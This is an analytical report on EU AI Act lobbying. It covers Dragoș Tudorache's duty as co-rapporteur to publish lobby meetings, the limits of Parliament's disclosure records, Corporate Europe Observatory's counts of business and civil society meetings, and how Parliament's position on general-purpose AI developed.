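# Dragoș Tudorache's published lobby meetings on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

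## What a rapporteur on the AI Act had to disclose

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian politician, was a member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 2019 to July 2024. He was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, so he had to publish his scheduled meetings with lobbyists about the law.

Tudorache began his career as a judge in 1997, built up legal departments for the OSCE and UN missions in Kosovo, and later worked for the European Commission, according to his OECD profile, *Dragoș Tudorache*. Between 2015 and 2017 he served in the Romanian government of Dacian Cioloș, including as minister of communications and minister of the interior. In Parliament he sat with the liberal Renew Europe group, became one of its vice-presidents, and chaired AIDA, the special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age.

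Tudorache became a rapporteur on the AI Act in December 2021. A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts and negotiates Parliament's position on a proposed law. The AI Act had two because two committees handled it jointly. Tudorache represented LIBE, the civil liberties committee, and Brando Benifei of the Socialists & Democrats represented IMCO, the internal market committee. Tudorache was no longer an MEP when he appeared on *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

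The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes four levels of risk. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, for instance in education, policing or migration, would have to pass an assessment before they went on sale. Chatbots would have to meet transparency requirements, and most other software would face few or no rules.

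A rapporteur has a lot of influence over the text of a law but can't settle it alone. He writes the first draft of Parliament's amendments, works out compromises with the shadow rapporteurs (the MEPs who follow the law for the other political groups), and speaks for Parliament in the trilogues, the closed negotiations with the Council and the Commission on the final wording. The committees and the full Parliament vote on what he brings them. The report that the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May under the names of Benifei and Tudorache contains some 360 pages of amendments to the Commission's text. The committees even changed the statement of purpose, moving "human centric and trustworthy" AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of the internal market, which the Commission had put first. Anyone who wanted to influence the law's wording therefore had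 good reason to seek a meeting with one of the two rapporteurs.

### The duty to publish, 2019 to October 2023

Parliament adopted the duty on 31 January 2019, despite resistance from the centre-right European People's Party, which forced a secret ballot. The clause on lobby meetings passed by four votes, according to a Euractiv story relayed in *European Parliament* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The revision of the rules as a whole passed by 496 votes to 114, with 33 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses rule on publication of meetings between MEPs and lobbyists*. The duty took effect with the new parliamentary term in July 2019.

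For most of Tudorache's work on the AI Act, the wording that applied to him was Rule 11 of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023). It required rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives, which they "shall" do "for each report". Other MEPs were only encouraged to publish theirs, with the word "should". Interest representative is the EU's term for anyone who seeks to influence its policy, so the duty covered meetings with NGOs and trade associations as well as companies, within the scope of the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of interest representatives. Under the rule, MEPs "should" also meet only registered lobbyists, but they were not forbidden to meet others.

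Rule 11 covered only meetings that were "scheduled" and, because it applied "for each report", only those about the report in question. A rapporteur on the AI Act therefore did not have to disclose a conversation in a corridor or over a conference dinner, and had to publish a scheduled meeting with a chipmaker about the Act but not one with the same firm about export policy. The duty also excluded meetings with foreign officials. Tudorache did not have to publish his meetings with people in Congress, the White House and the State Department in September 2023, which he discussed in Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023). As chair of AIDA, he probably came under the duty before he worked on the AI Act, since Rule 11 covered committee chairs and made no exception for special committees.

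The deadline for publishing meetings was loose. Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation, reproduced Parliament's guidance on timing in the *Explanatory on methodology and disclaimer* to one of its studies. An MEP had to publish a meeting before the committee voted on the report or, if the meeting took place after that vote, before the plenary vote. If a meeting fell too close to a vote to be published in time, the MEP had until the end of the following week.

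Tudorache became a rapporteur for the AI Act in December 2021, and the committees did not vote until May 2023. He could leave a meeting from his first weeks off the website for well over a year without breaking the rule. Any count made before the committee vote, such as Corporate Europe Observatory's in January 2023, could include only the meetings MEPs had already published.

### What an entry contains

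Entries appear on the MEP's profile page and on the law's page in the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's database of legislative procedures. The European Parliament also runs a search across all of them. An entry has fields for:

- the subject, in the MEP's own words
- the MEP's name
- the date and place
- the capacity in which the MEP met the visitor, such as rapporteur, shadow rapporteur or ordinary member
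- a "staff meeting" mark, where it applies
- the number of the legislative procedure, which for the AI Act is 2021/0106(COD)
- the committee
- the organisation or person on the other side of the table

The form has no field for what anyone said, how long the meeting lasted, who asked for it, or which papers the visitors handed over. The missing papers are probably the biggest loss, because lobbyists on a technical law often bring proposed wording, which readers could compare with the amendments. The entry shows only that a meeting took place and, at most, roughly what it was about. One entry on Parliament's search page gives the subject only as "Digital".

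Older entries are also harder to find. The European Parliament changed its data format in March 2022, and it warns that a search by a law's title or number will usually miss earlier meetings. This affects roughly Tudorache's first three months as rapporteur. Even if he published every meeting from that winter on time, a search for 2021/0106(COD) may return none of them, and a reader has to go through his profile page or try a free-text search instead.

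### Meetings with assistants

Until November 2023, the disclosure duty covered the MEP but not assistants, who could discuss the AI Act with any lobbyist and publish nothing. In Tudorache's office, this mattered most for Dan Nechita, his head of cabinet and a former adviser on digitalisation to Cioloș. According to *Dan F. Nechita*, a short biography from the legal publisher Lexxion, he covered the AI Act and oversaw the office's work in AIDA, LIBE and two other committees.

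One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant", since assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The assistant said that a company like Microsoft, with an office a hundred metres from Parliament, holds regular meetings so that it already has a connection when a proposal such as the AI Act arrives. Schyns named neither the assistant nor the office, and one anonymous interview is not enough to establish how common the practice was. It is plausible, though, because Tudorache probably could not have taken every meeting request himself. While the AI Act was going through, he also sat on the foreign affairs committee, the security and defence subcommittee, the inquiry into Pegasus spyware and the delegation to the United States.

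His record before November 2023 is therefore, at a minimum, a list of meetings he attended in person. A company that does not appear in it may still have spoken to his staff.

### The wider duty from 1 November 2023

The reform was a response to the Qatargate scandal, which broke in December 2022 with allegations that foreign governments had paid MEPs for favours. Parliament amended its rules on 13 September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to its press release *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023). The new duty took effect on 1 November 2023.

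The European Parliament's decision *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2023) requires every MEP to publish all scheduled meetings on parliamentary business with interest representatives. The requirement now also covers meetings with officials of non-EU countries, including their embassies, and meetings that assistants attend on the MEP's behalf. Under the Code of Conduct that the European Parliament (2023) put into force that November, an MEP may withhold a meeting from publication for "compelling reasons" of confidentiality, and must do so if publication would endanger someone. The MEP then declares the meeting to Parliament's President. Penalties for a breach can range from a reprimand to the loss of the daily allowance or suspension from Parliament's activities, either of which can last up to 60 days.

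The plan behind the reform was broader. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the 14 point Reform plan* (2023), a progress table from November 2023, describes an extension to members, assistants "and staff" and records the whole point as delivered, although the new article covers only members and their assistants. Parliament's managers did not have to declare their meetings until 1 September 2025, under a separate decision reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025).

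Tudorache had been a rapporteur for almost two years when the wider disclosure duty began, and the European Parliament's *Legislative Train* (2023) lists trilogue meetings before then, in June, July, September and October 2023. The reform could therefore affect only the end of the negotiations and the months until he left Parliament in July 2024. For that period, it could add to what he had to publish any meetings that Nechita or another assistant took for him, meetings with foreign governments, and meetings on subjects other than his own reports. He already had to publish his own meetings with lobbyists on the AI Act before the reform.

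The reform also requires rapporteurs to attach to their reports a list of everyone who gave them input on the law in question. This requirement did not apply to Tudorache, because the AI Act report was already more than five months old when it took effect. Under the old code, the list was voluntary.

### Compliance and data quality

Transparency International EU's *Parliament meetings* database gathers the entries MEPs have published since July 2019, and the organisation has analysed them several times. In *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings*, Kergueno (2020) found that 259 of 704 MEPs had published at least one meeting by the end of the first year. Only 16 of the 22 committee chairs had published any that they linked to a report. Kergueno could not tell how many of the others were in breach, because Parliament kept no central list of who had to publish meetings.

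Some of those required to publish their lobby meetings seem not to have known about the rule. When EUobserver asked committee chairs about missing meetings, Cristian Bușoi, who chaired the industry committee, appeared "somewhat unaware" of the rule and promised to publish whatever was outstanding, according to the outlet's *EU parliament chairs explain missing lobbyist meetings*. By July 2022 just over half of MEPs had used the publication system, according to Pearson's *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs* (2022). Pearson quoted a colleague, Vitor Teixeira, who complained that nobody oversaw or enforced the rules and that the rules didn't cover assistants or the political groups' advisers.

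On the AI Act, Schyns found that some MEPs required to publish their meetings did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them, and that two shadow rapporteurs from the far-right Identity and Democracy group published nothing even then. These findings don't show how diligently Tudorache disclosed his own meetings. His group, Renew, was one of only two in which more than half the members had published anything in the first year.

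In the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, MEPs published over 30,000 meetings, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025) attributes the rise largely to the reform that widened the duty to disclose. By late April 2026, MEPs had published 63,518 meetings, nearly as many as the 64,151 published in the whole of the previous five-year term (Kergueno, 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear*).

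Those totals cover all MEPs in a term when Tudorache no longer had a seat. They suggest that a large share of lobbying in Parliament went unpublished under the old rule. They cannot be used to estimate how many of his own meetings went unpublished, because many of the new entries come from MEPs who previously had no duty to publish their meetings, whereas he had one throughout his time as rapporteur.

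MEPs have declared more meetings, but compliance is still uneven. Porche counted 88 MEPs who had declared no meetings after a year, and thought it more likely that they had failed to declare them than that they had met nobody. Every member of the Greens had published at least one meeting, while nearly 40% of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group and the non-attached members combined had published none. One of the most common subjects listed was "exchange of views", from which readers cannot tell what the meeting was about. Porche also considered the sanctions too weak to deter anyone.

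An MEP can link an entry to the organisation's record in the Transparency Register or type a name instead, and MEPs still typed the name for about half of their meetings. Transparency International EU has found itself listed under its official title, "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", and under several shorter ones. In 2020 Kergueno found one business association under eight different names, some with typing errors. A computer cannot reliably match typed names to the register, which holds each organisation's category, head office and lobbying resources. MEPs are still allowed to meet unregistered lobbyists, who have no record there.

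This makes totals for any one company approximate. A researcher who wants to know how often MEPs met Google has to decide which spellings, subsidiaries and associations to count as Google. A reader can do that by hand for a single MEP, but doing it for the whole Parliament means checking tens of thousands of entries.

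## From AIDA chair to co-rapporteur, 2021 to January 2023

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Tudorache had no formal role in it. He chaired AIDA, the special committee Parliament had set up the year before to study AI in general. Parliament took another eight months to settle on its rapporteurs, and companies were already lobbying during that time. Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting within days of the proposal. In October 2021 Facebook told the office of Thierry Breton, one of the two commissioners behind the proposal, that it was in touch with member states and MEPs about the Act, according to minutes that Schyns obtained. The passage Schyns quotes names no MEP. As AIDA's chair, Tudorache would have been an obvious person to approach in those months, but that is only an inference.

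Parliament was also working on AI matters other than the Act. *Plenary speeches of Dragoş Tudorache*, a list from Parltrack, an independent project that makes Parliament's public data searchable, shows that he spoke on AI for consumers in May 2021 and on AI in policing and criminal justice in October 2021. Both debates belonged to separate procedures with their own file numbers. A company that met him about AI that year may have wanted to discuss either of these subjects rather than the Act.

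After he and Benifei became rapporteurs, their two committees held a first joint discussion of the proposal with Commission officials on 25 January 2022, which Parliament announced in the press notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). AIDA was still finishing its work that winter, and the full Parliament did not debate AIDA's subject, AI in a digital age, until 3 May 2022. Tudorache therefore held both posts for a few months, and a lobbyist could meet him as committee chair, as rapporteur or as an ordinary member.

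### Tudorache's own entries

It was not possible to consult his individual entries for January 2021 to January 2023, or to confirm whether either of the rapporteurs' reports includes a voluntary list of organisations that gave them input. According to Parliament's reply to a document request in *Communication between Danish MEP and Huawei*, entries from earlier terms remain on each member's page.

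According to the same reply, Parliament would normally hold no documents about an MEP's meeting with a lobbyist, even one on its own premises, because its administration has no access to members' private offices. Schyns could use freedom of information requests to get minutes of the Commission's talks with Microsoft and Google, but the same request about a meeting in Tudorache's office would probably produce nothing.

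Schyns mentions Tudorache only as a rapporteur and attributes no meeting to him. *The EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, includes one conversation in his office. The author interviewed him for publication while in Brussels for the association's 2022 congress, so the conversation shouldn't go into a tally of lobby meetings.

### The draft report and the amendments

The European Parliament issued the 161-page draft report on 20 April 2022. It was deliberately partial, and its explanatory statement describes the contents as "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree" (European Parliament, 2022). Benifei and Tudorache accepted the Commission's risk-based approach and wrote that no AI system should be excluded in advance, either through the definition of AI or through exceptions for particular types of system.

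That last point mattered to the large technology firms because their lobbying in 2022 was mainly about an exception involving general-purpose AI, which is AI that can serve many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission had left it out of its proposal because it reasoned that only high-risk uses needed rules. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, began bringing it in from November 2021. Google and Microsoft wanted the obligations to fall on whichever company adapted a general model to a risky task, not on the company that built the model. Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI at all.

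Some of this lobbying took place in public. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, set out the company's position at a Politico conference in April 2022, the month of the draft report. Google sponsored the meeting, and Schyns lists Benifei and Axel Voss, a shadow rapporteur from the European People's Party (EPP), among the participants, but not Tudorache. The meeting records probably did not include appearances at such events.

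By the deadline in June 2022, MEPs had filed thousands of amendments, and on general-purpose AI they were far apart:

- The Greens and the Left proposed to treat a system as high-risk whenever its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate", which would have covered general-purpose AI automatically.
- The EPP proposed a limited assessment for such systems, covering risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
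- Renew, Tudorache's group, wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The European Conservatives and Reformists proposed that general-purpose systems should not, by themselves, fall under the regulation.

Schyns points out that the justification for Renew's amendment, which referred to the roles of the various actors involved, echoed the companies' argument. Svenja Hahn, a shadow rapporteur from Renew, tabled the amendment with group colleagues, and Schyns does not name Tudorache among them. They cited a Council proposal as their model, so the companies were not the only possible source of the idea. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the draft report Tudorache had signed two months earlier, which rejected exceptions for particular types of system. His group's amendments are therefore a poor guide to his own position.

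### How the Observatory counted the meetings

Schyns's report for Corporate Europe Observatory, published in February 2023, gives figures for the lobbying of MEPs as a whole but no total for Tudorache.

The count used data that Parltrack collected from Parliament's website on 16 January 2023, which contained 35,287 lobby meetings on all subjects. Schyns treated a meeting as concerning AI if its "title" or "related" field mentioned AIDA or referred to AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in English, French, German or another language. This left 1,012 meetings, just under 3% of the total, with 551 different lobbyists. Schyns then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type, and left the type blank where there was no such information.

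| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share of 1,012 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public agencies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academia, think tanks and research institutes | 127 | 13% |
| Unspecified | 36 | 4% |

MEPs recorded 565 meetings with business, 391 with industry and 174 with trade associations. That is 55.8% of the 1,012 meetings, which Schyns rounds to 56%. Leaving out the unsorted meetings raises the share only to 58%. Many readers would not think of a government agency as a lobbyist, and also leaving out the meetings with public bodies raises the share to 69% (565 of 822). MEPs recorded more than four meetings with business for each one with civil society.

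Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18), Microsoft (14), Siemens (12), the campaign group European Digital Rights (11) and Meta (10). Bosch, Huawei, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and the internet companies' trade association DOT Europe had nine each. These figures don't show how many of the meetings, if any, were with Tudorache.

Three of the top ten organisations were civil society groups, which makes the ranking look more balanced than the full count. BEUC, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch had 38 meetings in total, about 29% of those recorded for civil society. Outside the top ten, there were far more business organisations than civil society groups. The six companies in the top ten accounted for only about 21% of industry meetings, and hundreds of other industry meetings were with firms that saw MEPs once or a few times.

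Google's 28 meetings also leave out any that associations held partly on its behalf, because a count by organisation lists those under the association's name. Large technology companies sit on the board of DOT Europe, and the sponsors of Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In September 2022, Allied for Startups signed a letter from BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988, opposing the rules on general-purpose AI. Allied for Startups told Schyns that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would also cover many European start-ups.

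Schyns acknowledged that gaps in the disclosure rules limited the count, but did not name the MEPs who failed to publish their meetings as required until the Observatory contacted them. The report also omits committee chairs from its description of who had to publish, which matters because Tudorache chaired AIDA.

Parliament's record had gaps but was better than the Council's, where national diplomats did not have to declare lobby meetings and no comparable count was possible. Civil society representatives told Schyns that they found Parliament more receptive than the Council.

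### Meetings on AI and meetings on the AI Act

Schyns's report describes the 1,012 meetings as "on AI", which is what the filter selected for. A text in Corporate Europe Observatory's own voice, carried by the news site PYMNTS, less carefully described the 565 business meetings as "on the AI Act". The Observatory also announced a later count as covering meetings on the Act, while Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* described the same count as covering meetings on AI.

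The dates alone show that the two can't be the same. Social Europe gives the period behind the 56% as 2019 to 2022. If the data start in July 2019, when the duty to publish took effect, about half of that period came before the Commission proposed the Act. Probably far fewer than half of the meetings took place before the proposal, because Schyns describes intense lobbying around the amendments in 2022. But some of the 565 must have been about something else, unless no company met an MEP about AI in the almost two years before the proposal.

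Voss's entries show how the filter works in practice. Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) lists three meetings on AI between him and SME Europe, a small-business association:

- On 24 June 2021 he met it as an ordinary member, with the subject "Artificial Intelligence".
- On 14 December 2021 he met it as an ordinary member again, about "AI in the Health Sector".
- On 7 September 2022 he met it as a LIBE shadow rapporteur, about the "AI Act".

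A search for AI would return all three entries, but only the last is explicitly about the Act. The first meeting may also have been about it, since the proposal was two months old, but that isn't clear from the entry. Counting only the explicit AI Act meetings is certain to miss some, and including others would require guessing.

The filter could also miss relevant meetings, because it would exclude a discussion of the Act listed under the subject "Digital" or "exchange of views" unless another field mentioned AI. The actual number of business meetings on the Act could therefore be higher or lower than 565.

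The mention of AIDA is the most important part of the filter for Tudorache. A meeting he published as the committee's chair would probably name AIDA, so the filter would count it even if it concerned uses of AI that the Act did not cover. The filter would also count such meetings from before December 2021, when he had no responsibility for the Act. He had to publish his meetings both as chair and as rapporteur, so they were more likely to be in the data than an ordinary member's. A ranking of MEPs built on this filter would therefore tend to place him high even if he had met no more lobbyists about the Act than his colleagues had. Anyone measuring lobbying on the Act itself would need to sort his entries by date, subject and the role in which he held each meeting.

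### The political groups

Schyns also broke the meetings down by political group. EPP and Renew members held 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left together held 13% of the industry meetings and nearly half of those with civil society. Schyns describes the Socialists & Democrats as more balanced. The far-right Identity and Democracy group had published no meetings on AI, which Schyns found hard to believe.

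In January 2023 the EPP and Renew had roughly 280 of Parliament's 705 seats, or about 40%. Their members' share of the industry meetings was about one and a half times their share of seats, while their share of the civil society meetings was a little over half their share of seats. The Greens and the Left had about 16% of the seats. Their share of the industry meetings was only slightly below that, but their share of the civil society meetings was about three times as large as their share of seats.

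If "industry" means the 391 meetings with companies and excludes trade associations, the percentages work out to about 240 meetings with companies and 30 with civil society for the EPP and Renew, or eight to one. For the Greens and the Left, they work out to about 50 with companies and just over 60 with civil society.

Seats are a crude measure, however, because lobbyists mostly want to meet the few MEPs working on a law. Renew's Tudorache held both the AIDA chair and one of the two rapporteur posts. His entries are included in the Renew figure, and without his own total we can't tell how much of the group's share comes from its politics and how much from his posts.

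## Parliament settles its position on general-purpose AI, January to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while Tudorache and Benifei were still negotiating Parliament's text with the shadow rapporteurs. Just after the launch, the Council proposed applying some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems too, and left the Commission to settle the hard questions later.

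By March 2023, the two rapporteurs had proposed that systems able to write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, should count as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report *Byte by byte*. The proposal would have based the label on something a system could do, when it had previously depended mostly on what people used the system for. On a literal reading, a chatbot that wrote product descriptions for an online shop would have faced the same rules as software that ranked job applicants. Axel Voss of the EPP objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

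The negotiators had little time to find an alternative. On 22 March, Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023) reported that the rapporteurs wanted to finish the talks in April, with two technical and three political meetings still to come. Kai Zenner, who worked in Voss's office, tweeted that the negotiators had by then gone through the whole text and many of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims.

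### What Parliament adopted instead

The two committees approved the report on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. Their text no longer made a system high-risk because it could write complex texts. Instead it set duties in tiers, most of them in a new Article 28b, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as follows:

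- General-purpose AI was not high-risk by default.
- Providers of foundation models had to demonstrate to the authorities the "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.
- Providers of generative foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, also had to make clear that a machine had produced the content, and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

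Parliament largely took its definition of a foundation model from a Stanford University paper, which described such a model as trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its text did not automatically classify foundation models as high-risk, but a company that built a hiring tool on one could still come under the high-risk rules because employment was among the eight areas the text listed.

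Parliament also loosened the high-risk category. Under the Commission's proposal, a system in any of those eight areas was automatically high-risk. Parliament let a provider notify the authorities that its system posed no significant harm and so fell outside the rules, but it also added a duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, according to its overview of the law (European Parliament, 2023). Tudorache then asked to send the file back to committee so that the trilogues could begin, and Parliament agreed, according to the minutes of the sitting (European Parliament, 2023).

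### The meetings MEPs published

Corporate Europe Observatory counted all MEPs' lobby meetings again, using data that Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. Of the 12,924 meetings dated 2023, 277 concerned AI, and 225 of those took place before the June vote. That is about 41 a month before the vote and 13 a month afterwards. The summer recess and late publication probably explain part of the drop, but lobbyists also had less reason to see MEPs once Parliament had fixed its position.

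March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each, for a combined 19. OpenAI, which was new among the top lobbyists, had seven meetings in the year to October, including the four in March.

| | Data of 16 January 2023 | Meetings dated 2023, in data of 12 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on all subjects | 35,287 | 12,924 |
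| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) |
| With civil society | 130 (13%) | about one in ten |

Business thus had between six and seven meetings for each one civil society had, up from just over four in the earlier data. But the rise in its share from 56% to two-thirds amounts to only about 30 meetings, since at the old share business would have had about 155 of the 277. A few busy offices could produce a difference of that size if they started or stopped publishing their meetings, and most MEPs were free to do either.

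The stated filters also differ. The January count included any entry that mentioned AIDA, while the description of the October count does not mention the committee. AIDA's wider remit probably drew more researchers and public officials than the negotiations on a law did. If so, including its meetings would lower the business share in the January count, regardless of how hard companies were lobbying.

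Late publication also affected the baseline. Between the two dates, the number of meetings on all subjects in the data grew by 16,559, from 35,287 to 51,846, but only 12,924 of the 51,846 took place in 2023. At least 3,600 older meetings must therefore have been added after January, unless Parltrack changed how it collected them. Some of those probably concerned AI, and the 56% figure excludes them.

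Corporate Europe Observatory also points out that the tech sector's lobbying budgets rose 16%, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million, around the time of the proposals on general-purpose AI. Those budgets paid for lobbying on every EU law that affected the companies, so the rise is weak evidence about lobbying on the AI Act.

### Tudorache's place in the count

Corporate Europe Observatory gives no figure for Tudorache's meetings and names no company or civil society group that met him between January and June. Some of the 67 meetings in March were very likely his, because he was one of the proposal's two authors and had to publish his meetings on it. The total isn't enough to determine how many were his, or whether he met OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta.

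The October data should be more complete for Tudorache than the January data were, because his deadlines for publishing meetings held before the June vote had passed months earlier. If he met those deadlines, the October data include every meeting on the Act that he had to disclose up to that vote.

The dates of Tudorache's published meetings matter more than their number. A meeting with OpenAI in early March could have been about the high-risk proposal, and one in April about the wording of Article 28b. A meeting in late May would have come too late to change the committees' text, but could still have covered amendments for the plenary or the coming trilogues.

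### What OpenAI and Microsoft said to one MEP

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Greens and one of the shadow rapporteurs, described some of her own meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI gave a presentation on what ChatGPT could do, as it often did in lobby meetings. It told her it was doing "all they could to ensure safe AI" and called for "flexibility". In March she met members of Microsoft's ethics team, who argued for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments.

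Such evidence is rare, since the published entries don't record what anyone said. But it is one politician's recollection, and van Sparrentak's group wanted stricter rules than the companies did. Her account does fit the minutes of a meeting between Microsoft and the Commission that month. Microsoft asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", in line with its lobbying the year before.

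Companies may have presented their case differently to Tudorache. He was a liberal and had written the proposal they disliked, so they had reason to spend more time on its wording with him than with a Green shadow rapporteur. But Microsoft is unlikely to have asked him for stricter rules than it requested from her.

### From access to influence

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying "appear[s] to have been successful", since Parliament moved away from the high-risk proposal in the months after the March peak. Part of the argument is sound. Companies had far more recorded access than civil society, they argued against binding rules on the technology itself, and the text moved in their direction. But there is no evidence here that Parliament would have kept the high-risk proposal without the lobbying.

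It is also unclear how much the text changed. The Observatory first describes the March proposal as covering systems that write complex texts without human oversight. When it argues that lobbying worked, it describes Parliament as abandoning high-risk requirements for "all general purpose AI systems", a much larger category that would also include, for example, models that only produce images. Parliament retreated further if the original proposal covered that whole category.

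The meetings peaked before the committees voted on the new text, which fits the Observatory's explanation and others equally well. Companies ask for meetings when a proposal threatens them, whether or not the meetings achieve anything. The talks were also due to end in April, so anyone with an interest in the Act had a reason to come in March. The published figures are monthly, so they don't show how many of the 67 meetings came before the proposal. The Observatory writes that the rapporteurs had made the proposal "by March", so they may have made it earlier.

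Some opposition inside Parliament also predated the March meetings. In their amendments of June 2022, the EPP, Renew and the European Conservatives and Reformists had all wanted lighter rules for general-purpose AI than the March proposal would have imposed. Together those groups held close to half the seats. Tudorache would have had to persuade his own group as well as Voss's. This earlier opposition makes the burst of meetings in March a less likely turning point, although the companies had also lobbied on general-purpose AI in 2022 and may have helped to form those positions.

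The rapporteurs also wanted more than a bare majority, because they would have to defend the text against the Council. Shortly before the committee vote, Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* reported that they expected the political groups to back them after the "latest adjustments", and quoted the hope of a strong majority in the plenary in June. On the day of the committee vote, Benifei called the result "this compromise text", according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Akt o umělé inteligenci* (2023). Only 7 of 103 committee members opposed the text, so it must have included some concession to the centre-right. The high-risk proposal is an obvious candidate, though the vote doesn't show that the rapporteurs gave it up to win that support.

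Voss's objection may have persuaded people on its merits. A rule that treats every use of a chatbot as high-risk fits poorly with a law that sorts AI by the harm a particular use can do. Article 28b avoided this problem by putting duties on the model's developer without declaring each use of the model dangerous. But Microsoft was making much the same argument about applications and technology, so even an MEP who found it convincing could have heard it first from a lobbyist.

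If lobbying influenced Parliament's text, it won the companies only part of what they had asked for. Article 28b placed mandatory duties on the developers of foundation models, whereas Google and Microsoft had wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that adapted the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Researchers at Stanford found that most providers did not yet meet Parliament's proposed requirements. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights called Parliament's position "much less broad than the previous work on general-purpose systems". Microsoft later welcomed it as a "more targeted approach", while still asking for changes.

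In CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview apparently from 2022, Tudorache said that 80 to 90% of AI would escape regulation under the Act, and that his one big objective as a liberal was "that we don't stifle innovation". He also wanted AI developers and users' representatives to be involved whenever the EU revised the list of high-risk uses. Someone with these views would have been open to a narrower proposal before any company asked him for one. He would also have seen meetings with developers as a normal part of the job, so even a long list of them would not show that they had changed his mind.

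By May 2023 he was urging the institutions to finish before the end of the parliamentary term, in an interview introduced by Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional*. A rapporteur short of time has good reason to drop a proposal that could split his majority, but neither interview is direct evidence of why he dropped this one.

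Opposition in Parliament and the need for a broad majority seem enough to explain why the high-risk proposal failed. Lobbying may well have strengthened that opposition and affected the wording of Article 28b, but meeting counts can't establish either. The best test would be to compare each change between the successive drafts from March to May with the dated proposals that companies had sent to the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs.

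### Comparing texts instead of counting meetings

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, have tried a version of this comparison on a large scale. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) looked for MEPs and lobby groups that took similar positions, whether or not they had met. It covered the 2014–2019 parliamentary term, before the AI Act existed.

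The researchers downloaded documents from the websites of trade associations, professional bodies, trade unions and NGOs in the Transparency Register. A classifier identified 48,970 likely position papers from 2,558 organisations, and language models summarised them. For the MEPs, the researchers collected 51,432 plenary speeches and almost 105,000 amendments. They gave a language model the old and new wording of an amendment and had it write the sentence a lobbyist might have used to ask for the change. A program then scored how closely each MEP's texts matched those of each organisation.

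No list of proven links between MEPs and lobbyists exists, so Suresh and colleagues checked their scores against two substitutes. One was 8,754 pairs in which an MEP had retweeted an organisation or the organisation had retweeted the MEP. The other was 1,365 pairs with a published meeting after 2019, covering only the 125 re-elected MEPs with a match in the data. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.77, which means it scores a random linked pair higher than a random unlinked pair about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

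This method shows what a lobby group wanted, which meeting records do not. A reader can check the matching passages behind a high score and judge how similar they are. The method can also find an MEP and an organisation that agree but never published a meeting. It cannot show who persuaded whom or whether they had agreed all along, and Suresh and colleagues say explicitly that a link does not imply influence. They published results only for groups of MEPs and lobbies, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation with a false match.

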